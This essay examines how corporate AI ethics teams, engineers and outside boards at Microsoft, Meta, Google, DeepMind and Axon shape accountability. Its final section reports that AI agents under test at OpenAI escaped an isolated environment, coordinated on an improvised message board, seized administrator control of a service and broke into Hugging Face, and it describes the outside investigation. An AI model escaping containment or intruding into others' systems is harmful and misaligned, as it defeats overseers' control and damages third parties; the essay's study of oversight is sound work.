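Teams often called in the ethics staff after training a model but before releasing it. This left little time to change anything and, if the accountability experiments are a guide, encouraged teams to defend what they had already built. Some engineers who were offered tools for measuring how a model treats different groups asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, though often there was no required score. This resembles the fear of Johnsson and colleagues that people under review will follow rules without understanding their purpose. But engineers may ask for a number whenever they are given a requirement, and nobody knows whether these engineers reasoned any better before the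 company had an ethics team.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies, to see whether things had improved as the field matured. The interviewees had established some routines, such as standard documents and steps in the release process, but still had no authority over products. They got their way most easily when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the business term for the most basic version of a product that a company can sell.

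In the invented case of the chatbot for teenagers, bad advice about fasting would count as a quality problem, so an ethics team could probably get it fixed. The team would find it much harder to ask whether the company should offer lonely thirteen-year-olds a chatbot to confide in.

Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) summarises Ali's recommendations for strengthening review. She wants ethics staff to have the authority to require fixes before a release, and wants review to start when a team first has the idea for a product. Some of her interviewees suggested a bonus for teams that make a product less biased or drop one with a serious flaw. Some companies already ask product teams for an early impact assessment, which ethics staff check. Ali favours this, though she warns that a team might tick the steps it is willing to take and ignore the ones that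 require thought. Wade and Yokoi, who would rather train all staff than rely on a board, could accept the bonuses but would presumably be less keen on giving ethics staff the power to require fixes.

### Engineers who see the problem but can't fix it

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers to describe ethical concerns about systems they had worked on or been asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents, who had been programming for 17 years on average. The most common worries were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

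One engineer's manager wanted a workplace app to track employees' locations. Most employees had installed it on their own phones, so the engineer proposed switching off the tracking when they were off site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work. Another engineer was told to round off the coordinates of houses in a system that decided who could buy certain insurance. He realised that this would wrongly turn some people away and suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

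Others had more success. An engineer who found an error in safety software for construction cranes got a big investigation straight away because a series of accidents had worried everybody. Another refused to roll out a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, which made the managers reconsider. A researcher who worried about surveillance steered his project from identifying faces to checking whether two pictures show the same person by telling management that the team was short of staff.

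Engineers' success in objecting depended largely on how much they could risk losing. People with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, and one interviewee pointed out that workers on some US visas must find a new job quickly or leave the country. Others thought resigning was pointless because the company would hire a replacement, although two believed their departure had probably ended the project.

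These engineers noticed a problem and often had a sensible solution, but lacked the power to carry it out. They were disempowered rather than deskilled, and no ethics board was to blame, since their managers and clients held the power from the start. A board that could tell the client to listen might have helped the engineer who worried about insurance.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, so their study is not evidence against deskilling. Anyone who had lost the ability to notice a problem would have had nothing to report. The interviews by Widder and Nafus are slightly more helpful. Their participants could think about harm quite well once they stepped outside their role as engineers, which suggests that they still had the ability but did not use it at work.

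More recent surveys don't settle whether staff have lost skill at recognising ethical problems. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a study from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, in which more than half of 421 developers admitted regretting the social impact of a project at their current company. They could evidently recognise a problem afterwards, but we can't tell whether they would once have recognised it sooner. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with ethical principles varied. Those who knew little may never have known more. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, does not include loss of skill among the four common barriers it identifies, which are the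 belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, modularity and organisational culture.

Staff therefore say a good deal about disempowerment and something about responsibility shift, but almost nothing that bears on deskilling. When they describe disempowerment, they mostly talk about bosses, clients and launch dates, and the reviewers they mention are fellow employees with less power than the teams they advise. An outside board could be just as weak. A strong one might take power from engineers or give them more, but these studies don't show which.

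### Microsoft closes its ethics and society team

If reviewers and specialists weaken a product team's sense of responsibility, removing them should strengthen it. Microsoft gave roughly this reason for shrinking its Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest in 2020. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the company cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023.

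John Montgomery, a vice president for AI at Microsoft, told the team in October that it was evolving rather than going away, by "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". He said a central hub would pass its abilities and responsibilities on to those teams. Most members moved to other parts of the company, so some of their expertise may have gone to product teams, as he promised.

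In a recording that Platformer obtained, Montgomery also gave a less flattering reason, that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. When one employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concern about harm to society, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. The recording suggests that speed mattered more to the company than whether there can be too much focus on AI ethics, a question that Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, supposed it must have asked itself.

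Former members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team said that product teams couldn't do the ethics work alone. People would read the principles that the company's Office of Responsible AI wrote and say, "I don't know how this applies". The Ethics and Society team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

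Morley and colleagues, and Wade and Yokoi, want employees to exercise their own ethical judgement, which takes practice. Microsoft is a poor example of the critics' remedy because it closed a team that gave employees this practice. The company told Platformer that more people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI were now accountable for applying its principles, and that everyone at Microsoft shared this duty. If everyone is accountable for a product, it is hard to know whom to ask about it, though a statement to the press may not reflect how the company assigns jobs.

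The team's main dispute with a product team also began before the ethics team closed, so the closure did not cause it. In a 2022 memo, its members warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists almost perfectly. They proposed blocking artists' names and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its first few countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool to address the concerns. By the employees' account, the ethics team was already as weak as the ones Ali and colleagues describe, and the product team made the decision.

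Platformer wrote about the closure within days, too early to tell whether product teams became more careful. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI and had three groups working on AI risks after the layoffs, so its product teams still had specialists to rely on.

### Meta lets product teams assess their own risks

For years, human reviewers at Meta checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm minors or spread false or toxic content. Product teams could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

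Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire. In most cases an AI system immediately returns a list of risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for human review.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for new and complicated ones, and auditing the system's decisions. According to the documents, it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A chatbot for teenagers would fall into at least two of these categories.

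Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed serious risks. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut out duplicated work and that a company can't be both fast and thorough without more AI. But she wanted people to keep a check on the system.

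Krieger's objection applies to any company that gives decisions back to its product teams, with or without AI. Unless the company also teaches people to judge risks and rewards them for doing it well, it has only removed a check on their decisions.

Meta's plan also differs from the critics' remedy in that it gave the product teams more power but had a machine do much of the judging. An engineer who fills in a form and receives a list of requirements has less reason to think about why they matter than one who must explain herself to a sceptical colleague. If deskilling happens at all, this seems a likely place for it, since engineers may get less practice in using their new authority.

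Allyn and Bond's sources were making predictions, because Meta had begun the change only weeks earlier. One former executive expected more harm because more products would launch with less scrutiny. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the European Union. It might therefore be useful to compare Europe with the rest of the world, although Meta also faces stricter laws in Europe.

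Meta has measured the results of automated review for a different purpose, finding faults in code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Changes that went through it caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. But the system is designed to select low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. People also tend to notice faulty code quickly, whereas they might take years to notice that a feature makes teenagers unhappy.

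Meta could test its product reviews more fairly by also sending a random sample of the automated cases to human reviewers, without showing them the automated decisions. It could then count the risks that the human and automated reviews each missed. To find out whether product teams themselves had become more careful, Meta would need to look at what they had tested before they filled in the form.

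## The record of external boards at technology companies

An outside board usually leaves a fuller public record than an internal ethics team, because its members can publish their advice and journalists can report what the company did with it. The record can show who made a decision, who had to explain it, and what the company changed afterwards. But it comes mostly from executives and board members, and seldom from the engineers whose judgement critics of review worry about.

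### DeepMind Health and Google

DeepMind Health's panel had nine unpaid members, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. They could publish their criticisms but could not stop a project. DeepMind was building an app to warn hospital doctors about kidney injury. In 2015, before the panel existed, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had agreed to share the records of about 1.6 million patients with the company. The UK's data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law by sharing them. DeepMind then admitted that it had seen the app as a tool for doctors and had not realised it needed to answer to patients and the public.

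The reviewers published their first annual report the same week and pressed the company to be more open. DeepMind still made its own decisions and had to explain itself despite having reviewers. But the regulator, not the reviewers, established that the sharing was unlawful.

In 2018 the reviewers asked how DeepMind would make money from the health service and how much power the company might gain over it. That November DeepMind announced that the app's team would move to Google, and said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel closed when patients had the most reason to ask what Google would do with their records.

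Google's own outside council lasted nine days. The company announced it on 26 March 2019. Its eight unpaid members would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as face recognition, and Google could ignore their advice. One member was Floridi, who later co-wrote the warning that boards could deskill employees. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. A third member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April.

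The petition shows that many Google employees had not left ethics to the outsiders. They acted on their own view of who should advise the company and won within days. But the council never reviewed anything, so the episode isn't evidence of how staff behave after years of review. The protesters also gained no say over Google's products, because the same managers still made those decisions after the council closed.

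### Axon's drone

Axon's board had more influence than either of these, at least for a time. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected and involved surveillance cameras that the members had not had time to consider. They objected publicly. Smith paused the project within days, but nine of them resigned anyway because they had lost confidence in the company.

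Smith made the decision and explained it at length under his own name. The board does not seem to have weakened his sense of responsibility. If anything, he felt so responsible for stopping school shootings that he wouldn't wait for advice. A company can therefore take responsibility for its choices openly, as critics of boards ask, and still choose badly. The board could not stop the announcement. Its members' criticism probably helped to stop the project, though many other people also objected.

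### Why Facebook created the Oversight Board

In *The internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), gave his reason for creating an external board. He agreed with lawmakers, who often told him that Facebook had too much power over speech, and had come to believe that the company "shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech" on its own. Later that year, in *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019), he promised that neither he nor his team would be able to overturn the board's rulings on whether content stayed up.

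Critics of review treat the loss of authority inside a company as a harm, but Zuckerberg presented it as the benefit. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Taking away an engineer's power to delay a dangerous launch removes a protection for the public, but many people thought executives should never have had the power to silence a politician alone.

Douek (2024), a law professor at Stanford, points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that Mark Zuckerberg first floated the idea of the board in April 2018, about a week before a congressional hearing at which lawmakers attacked him. Douek suggests that he may have wanted to give up power so that people could see justice done, or that he may have wanted to hand the most controversial decisions to someone else.

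Meta also gave up less power than Zuckerberg's speech suggested. Under the board's charter, Meta must follow a ruling on an individual post, but it only has to respond publicly to a recommendation about its general rules. The board had no say over advertising or how Facebook decides which posts to promote. The charter provides no way to enforce even the binding rulings, so they hold only as long as Meta chooses to follow them. Douek compares the arrangement to authoritarian governments that let courts be fairly independent while keeping important matters away from them.

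### The Trump referral

On 6 January 2021, a mob attacked the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes from the presidential election. President Donald Trump posted a video and a written message on Facebook that told the rioters to go home but also praised them. Facebook removed both posts and suspended him, at first for 24 hours and then indefinitely. Two weeks later, it asked the Oversight Board whether it had been right.

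| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2021 | Remove two posts and block Trump for 24 hours | Facebook |
| 7 January 2021 | Extend the block indefinitely | Facebook |
| 21 January 2021 | Refer the case to the board | Facebook |
| 5 May 2021 | Uphold the suspension, but reject its indefinite length | Oversight Board |
| 4 June 2021 | Set a suspension of two years | Facebook |
| January 2023 | Let Trump return | Meta |

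The board agreed that the posts broke Facebook's rules against praising people engaged in violence, and that the risk of more violence justified the suspension. But Facebook's published rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. They allowed it to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period, or close it permanently. Facebook had also given no criteria for ending the suspension. In its summary, the Oversight Board accused the company of applying a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board "to avoid its responsibilities". The board declined to choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to choose and justify one, based on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm.

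This is the clearest case of a reviewer handing a decision back to a company. Doctors complained that hospital ethics committees wouldn't take a stand, but those committees could only give advice. The Oversight Board could make a binding ruling. It judged Facebook's conduct, then used that power to order the company to choose the penalty itself and answer for it, and told it what a good decision would have to take into account.

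According to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), Facebook asked whether it had been right to block Trump "for an indefinite amount of time" and invited more general advice about suspending political leaders. It did not explicitly ask the board to choose a penalty, but a simple yes or no would still have let it avoid responsibility for the decision. If the board had approved an indefinite ban, Facebook could have kept Trump off for years and cited the ruling, and if the board had overturned the ban, Facebook could have blamed it for his return. Writing for the company, Clegg (2021) noted in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts* that the board had not specified how long the penalty should last, which suggests that Facebook had hoped it would.

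Facebook suspended Trump before involving anyone else, so having a board did not stop it from acting in an emergency. It is less clear whether executives chose an indefinite penalty because they expected to hand the decision to the board. Twitter and YouTube, which had no board that could rule on the case, provide a rough comparison. Twitter banned Trump permanently on 8 January. YouTube suspended him with no fixed end date and let him back in 2023, so a company can put off a hard decision even without a board to refer it to.

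Douek thinks making such decisions was exactly the board's job, and that it declined to make this one to avoid a public outcry and a confrontation with Facebook. She calls the ruling politically deft but "an abdication of duty", and describes a similar pattern in later cases. In 2022, Meta asked whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later, the board told it to keep its policy for the time being, consult more people and reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing. When a case raised the question of which bodies' nipples Instagram may show, the board told Meta to define clear criteria that respected human rights.

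Critics who worry that companies will shift responsibility to a board should welcome all three answers, because each left the company to do its own thinking. No board could satisfy both these critics and Douek, who wants the board to decide more. The Trump ruling holds up better than the COVID-19 opinion. Designing penalties was Facebook's job, and the board gave it a standard that outsiders could later use to judge its choice. In the COVID-19 opinion, the board told Meta to reassess 80 medical claims, which mostly repeated the question Meta had asked.

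In June 2021 Facebook chose to suspend Trump for two years from the date of his initial suspension, and published rules on penalties for public figures during unrest. When Meta let him return in 2023, the board publicly pointed out that it had played no part in the decision.

Hetzner (2025) mistakenly wrote in Fortune, in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*, that the board itself had banned Trump. Facebook had suspended him four months before the board ruled. One journalist's mistake doesn't show what the public believes, but it resembles the result of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, in which people who delegated an unfair choice escaped much of the blame. Here the company escaped some of the blame even though the board had refused to take the decision.

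Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* describes how Meta could benefit each time the board overrules it, because the board becomes more credible and can absorb more blame for unpopular decisions. But the article reports that Meta withdrew a 2022 request for the board's advice on moderating posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because it feared that Russia might punish employees or their families for whatever the board said. The board replied that Meta was still responsible for considering the questions carefully.

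### More than 200 decisions

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up similar bodies. They report that, as of July 2026, the board had issued over 200 decisions that bound Meta and over 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, gives the same percentage but describes those recommendations simply as "implemented". The difference matters because the 75% could include recommendations from which Meta adopted only the easy parts.

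Some of the changes are substantial. Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they broke when it removes a post. It wrote a protocol for crises such as wars and riots. Its software automatically removes copies of images stored in banks of forbidden images. After the board found that one mistaken entry could take down thousands of harmless posts, Meta set up an internal team to manage these banks. Users who commit a first minor offence can take a short course instead of receiving a penalty, and nearly three million started one in three months of 2025.

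Another dispute concerned "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users an extra review before Meta removed them. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, explains that harmful posts stayed up for days during this review, which is when most people see them. The board made more than 32 recommendations about cross-check. The co-chairs say Meta has kept its promises to carry out the board's rulings and respond publicly to its recommendations.

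By these accounts, the board has made Meta more answerable. Staff who once changed a rule privately now have to tell outsiders why they accept or reject a proposal. Douek agrees that Meta has made real reforms, some of which campaigners had sought for years without success. But she complains that the board counts the steps Meta takes and seldom finds out whether they help anyone. For example, the board reported that its advice had sent more posts to human reviewers, which is an improvement only if those reviewers make better decisions.

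The five-year report gives some results, which partly answer her. After Meta relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", the daily number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%. After it allowed a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% among the accounts studied. These figures show that the recommendations affected what people could say. Whether that is good depends on how many of the extra posts praised violence, which the percentages don't measure.

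After failures during Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta in 2023 to develop a way of measuring how well it protects elections and to publish the results. In October the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as how many accounts it had removed. Meta had recently taken down accounts belonging to political activists in the US and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the first mistake, and that an internal team of experts should have reviewed the second.

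### What Meta decides without the board

In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Michael McConnell, then one of the board's co-chairs, told a radio interviewer that the change to the hate speech rules came as a surprise. Speaking for himself, he said it looked like "buckling to political pressure".

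That April, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had not said publicly whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. The board heard about one of the largest changes to Meta's speech rules in years only after Meta had decided on it. Meta was entitled to do this, because it had promised to obey the board only on individual posts. But Zuckerberg had said in 2019 that the company shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech on its own, and this was one of its most important.

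Responsibility does not appear to have shifted here, since Zuckerberg announced the policy himself and gave his reasons, much as Smith did at Axon. The weakness was that nobody outside the company could question those reasons before the policy took effect. A few months later, Meta also began to automate its internal reviews of product risk.

The board regained some influence over what followed. Meta asked it how to extend "community notes", in which users add context to one another's posts, to countries outside the United States. The board advised caution where governments are repressive or elections are dangerous. The Oversight Board (2026) noted in September that Meta was following its advice to test the notes before expanding them, starting in 16 Latin American countries. But the board had not yet received the first report it had requested, on how Meta would decide which countries were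 safe enough, so it could not yet check how careful Meta was being.

The Oversight Board's scope has also widened. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the board will for the first time examine the company's approach to disabling accounts. Trump's case had also involved accounts, but the board heard it only because Facebook chose to refer it.

The board's dependence on Meta for money is a more serious problem. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board at the start and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take this money back, even if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that the company had cut its funding significantly, planned further cuts, and had told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Sources also said that Meta was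 referring fewer cases.

The following month, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that new money would keep the board running through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to it. According to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), the board didn't disclose the amount, but Meta had promised in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three years. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the new sum at $13 million. Members who want the board to survive beyond 2028 now have a reason to avoid upsetting Meta, even if their individual rulings are independent.

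### Symbolic boards and shifted responsibility

People often call boards like Google's ethics washing. A common form of ethics washing is the symbolic ethics office, which appears to promote ethical conduct but changes nothing. Outsiders can check for it by comparing a company's claims with its conduct, without knowing what anyone there thinks. Responsibility shift is a separate problem, and a company can have either one without the other. To check for it, one has to compare how much care employees take with and without review.

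| | Staff take as much care as before | Staff take less care because of the board |
|---|---|---|
| The board changes the company's decisions | Neither problem | Responsibility shift |
| The company advertises the board, but it changes nothing | Ethics washing | Both problems |

The worst combination is at the bottom right. In the earlier calculation, a board that catches none of the problems a team misses does harm if the team becomes any less careful. A purely symbolic board can't take decisions away from anyone, but it can still mislead the staff. An engineer who believes the press release about the board's distinguished members may run fewer tests on a chatbot, even though the board will never see it.

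One way to tell whether an ethics office is symbolic is whether it has power. Hickson and colleagues argued in 1971 that a department has power if it handles uncertainty that other departments face, is hard to replace, and is so central that the company's work would soon suffer without it. Google's council fails this test. It would have met once a quarter to give non-binding advice, and the company carried on as usual after closing it.

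Whether a company depends on its board is too strict a test for outside boards. Axon went on selling Tasers after most of its board resigned, yet the board's advice had kept face recognition off Axon's police cameras. Facebook would also keep running without the Oversight Board, which has changed Facebook's rules many times. Outsiders can influence a company through good arguments or the threat of bad publicity, even if the company doesn't depend on them. A better test is whether the company made different decisions because of the board.

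A board with real power can still be a form of ethics washing if it is too small for the company or if the company follows it only when convenient. Meta comes closest to the second case. It has obeyed its Oversight Board on individual posts, as the board's charter requires, but in January 2025 it rewrote the rules for all users without consulting the board. That went against the spirit of the broader promise in Zuckerberg's speeches, so whether it was ethics washing depends on whether Meta is held to the speeches or only to the charter.

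At all four companies, the evidence that boards were weak or bypassed is much stronger than the evidence that they made anyone careless. The closest case to a shift in responsibility is the Trump referral, in which senior executives tried to hand the board a decision they already knew was theirs.

### Judging skill from the outside

None of these histories shows whether review made staff better or worse at noticing ethical problems, because nobody tested employees before a board was set up and again a few years later. A company's decisions are a poor substitute for such tests, since an executive may have overruled staff who noticed the problem. Axon's engineers, for example, might have had ethical concerns about the school drone.

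Even an obvious mistake may reveal little about anyone's judgement. In 2020, the Oversight Board took up the removal of an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which the company had taken down for nudity. The company then restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the board ruled anyway. An automated system had made the original mistake, so the case wasn't evidence that a moderator had lost the ability to tell a health campaign from pornography. At most, it suggests that people at the company checked the decision more carefully once they knew outsiders were reviewing it.

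How often the board overrules Meta can't measure the skill of Meta's staff either, because the board picks unusually hard or important cases. If it overruled Meta more often next year, the staff might have become worse, or the board might have picked harder cases.

Most of Meta's staff also have little contact with the board. The board has made two hundred decisions in five and a half years, or about three a month, while Douek reports that the company makes millions of decisions about speech every hour. A typical moderator could work there for years without the board reviewing any of her decisions. If review does weaken judgement, the effect should appear first among the few people who write Meta's rules and draft its replies to the board. Researchers could give them unfamiliar cases and compare their answers with those of rule-writers at YouTube, which has no such board, though differences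 in whom the two companies hire could also affect the results.

Axon might have been a better test case. The same outsiders advised it for four years, often while products were still being planned, so its product managers had much more direct experience of review. After most of the board left in 2022, a researcher could have followed those managers to see whether they raised more, fewer, or the same number of concerns themselves.

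## Outside evaluators and employees' voice at frontier AI developers

The boards at Axon and Meta dealt mainly with executives. Outside organisations that test AI models work more closely with engineers, because they need the engineers' data and often their help in understanding it. This makes the testers' work a more direct test of whether outside oversight weakens employees or supports them. The fullest recent example involves OpenAI, one of the "frontier" developers that build the most capable models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

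### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how the agents had behaved. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They could not query the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

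The investigators depended on OpenAI's staff at almost every step. They questioned nine researchers in some depth about the agents and how the company had compiled the data. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their early private reports, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which corrected some misunderstandings. For example, a recurring name that had looked like a phase of a project turned out to belong to an agent. An OpenAI researcher also helped them check that nearly 19 million other entries did not look like messages.

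METR had relied on OpenAI's word before, when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5. METR explains in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. An outside evaluator that relies on a company's word needs insiders who will tell it when the data is incomplete.

The terms of the 2026 investigation favoured OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The terms excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, and whether its plans to prevent a repeat were good. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published version. The investigators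 say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar reason to be lenient with the banks that hired them.

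Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wrote that the work was in no sense independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data proved inadequate. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions, but only about questions OpenAI had agreed to let them ask.

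### What staff had already noticed

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several early signals. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June an automated alert led responders to the same kind of activity in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This account suggests a different problem from the one critics of outside review might suspect, which is that OpenAI's engineers had relaxed because somebody else was watching.

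A week later the agents' activity knocked out a software service. Staff took it offline, found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, and closed the gaps they knew about. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not realize that the agents' messages to one another mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

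METR started its investigation on 29 July, so it can't have caused any of this. It had evaluated OpenAI's models before, and some employees may have relied on outsiders in a general way, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they did. The account is much closer to the argument about scattered knowledge in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Several groups each saw part of the danger, and nobody with enough authority put the parts together. If anyone on duty in June had wanted to stop the test, an evaluator with a standing right to ask about such alerts would have been a useful ally.

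### What OpenAI then decided

On 18 August, two days after the investigators' last visit and eight days before they published, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The technical report sets out a plan to strengthen security, watch agents' reasoning more closely, do more to make models behave as intended, and centralize incident response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it had already improved its monitoring.

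OpenAI says the outside investigation informed its own analysis, so the investigators may have influenced these decisions. But they did not see the company's report before it came out, and their remit did not include judging the plan. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give OpenAI credit for letting outsiders in at all, but object that the company chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and now decides what to do about the findings.

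METR could not approve a test, stop one or overrule an engineer who wanted to stop one. That is a serious weakness in its position as a check on OpenAI, but it also means METR took no authority away from the staff. OpenAI also gave its own explanation of what had happened rather than leaving that to METR. A company could still use a report like this to look more closely supervised than it is, which is a reason to suspect ethics washing.

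### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which the newspaper did not name. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which accused them of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

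The three researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes their side of the dispute, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

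OpenAI rejected this on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* still described a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after investigating how they handled information. Korbak's account suggests that his case probably involved METR, though OpenAI has not confirmed this in the statements the Associated Press quotes. The record does not show whether the company had good grounds. Korbak's job included talking to METR, but he could still have broken a sensible rule about what to send it. Balesni could have removed everything he considered sensitive but left in something his managers considered sensitive. To tell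 whether the rule was a pretext, one would need to know what the three shared, what the policy forbade, and how OpenAI treats employees who break the same policy for reasons unrelated to safety.

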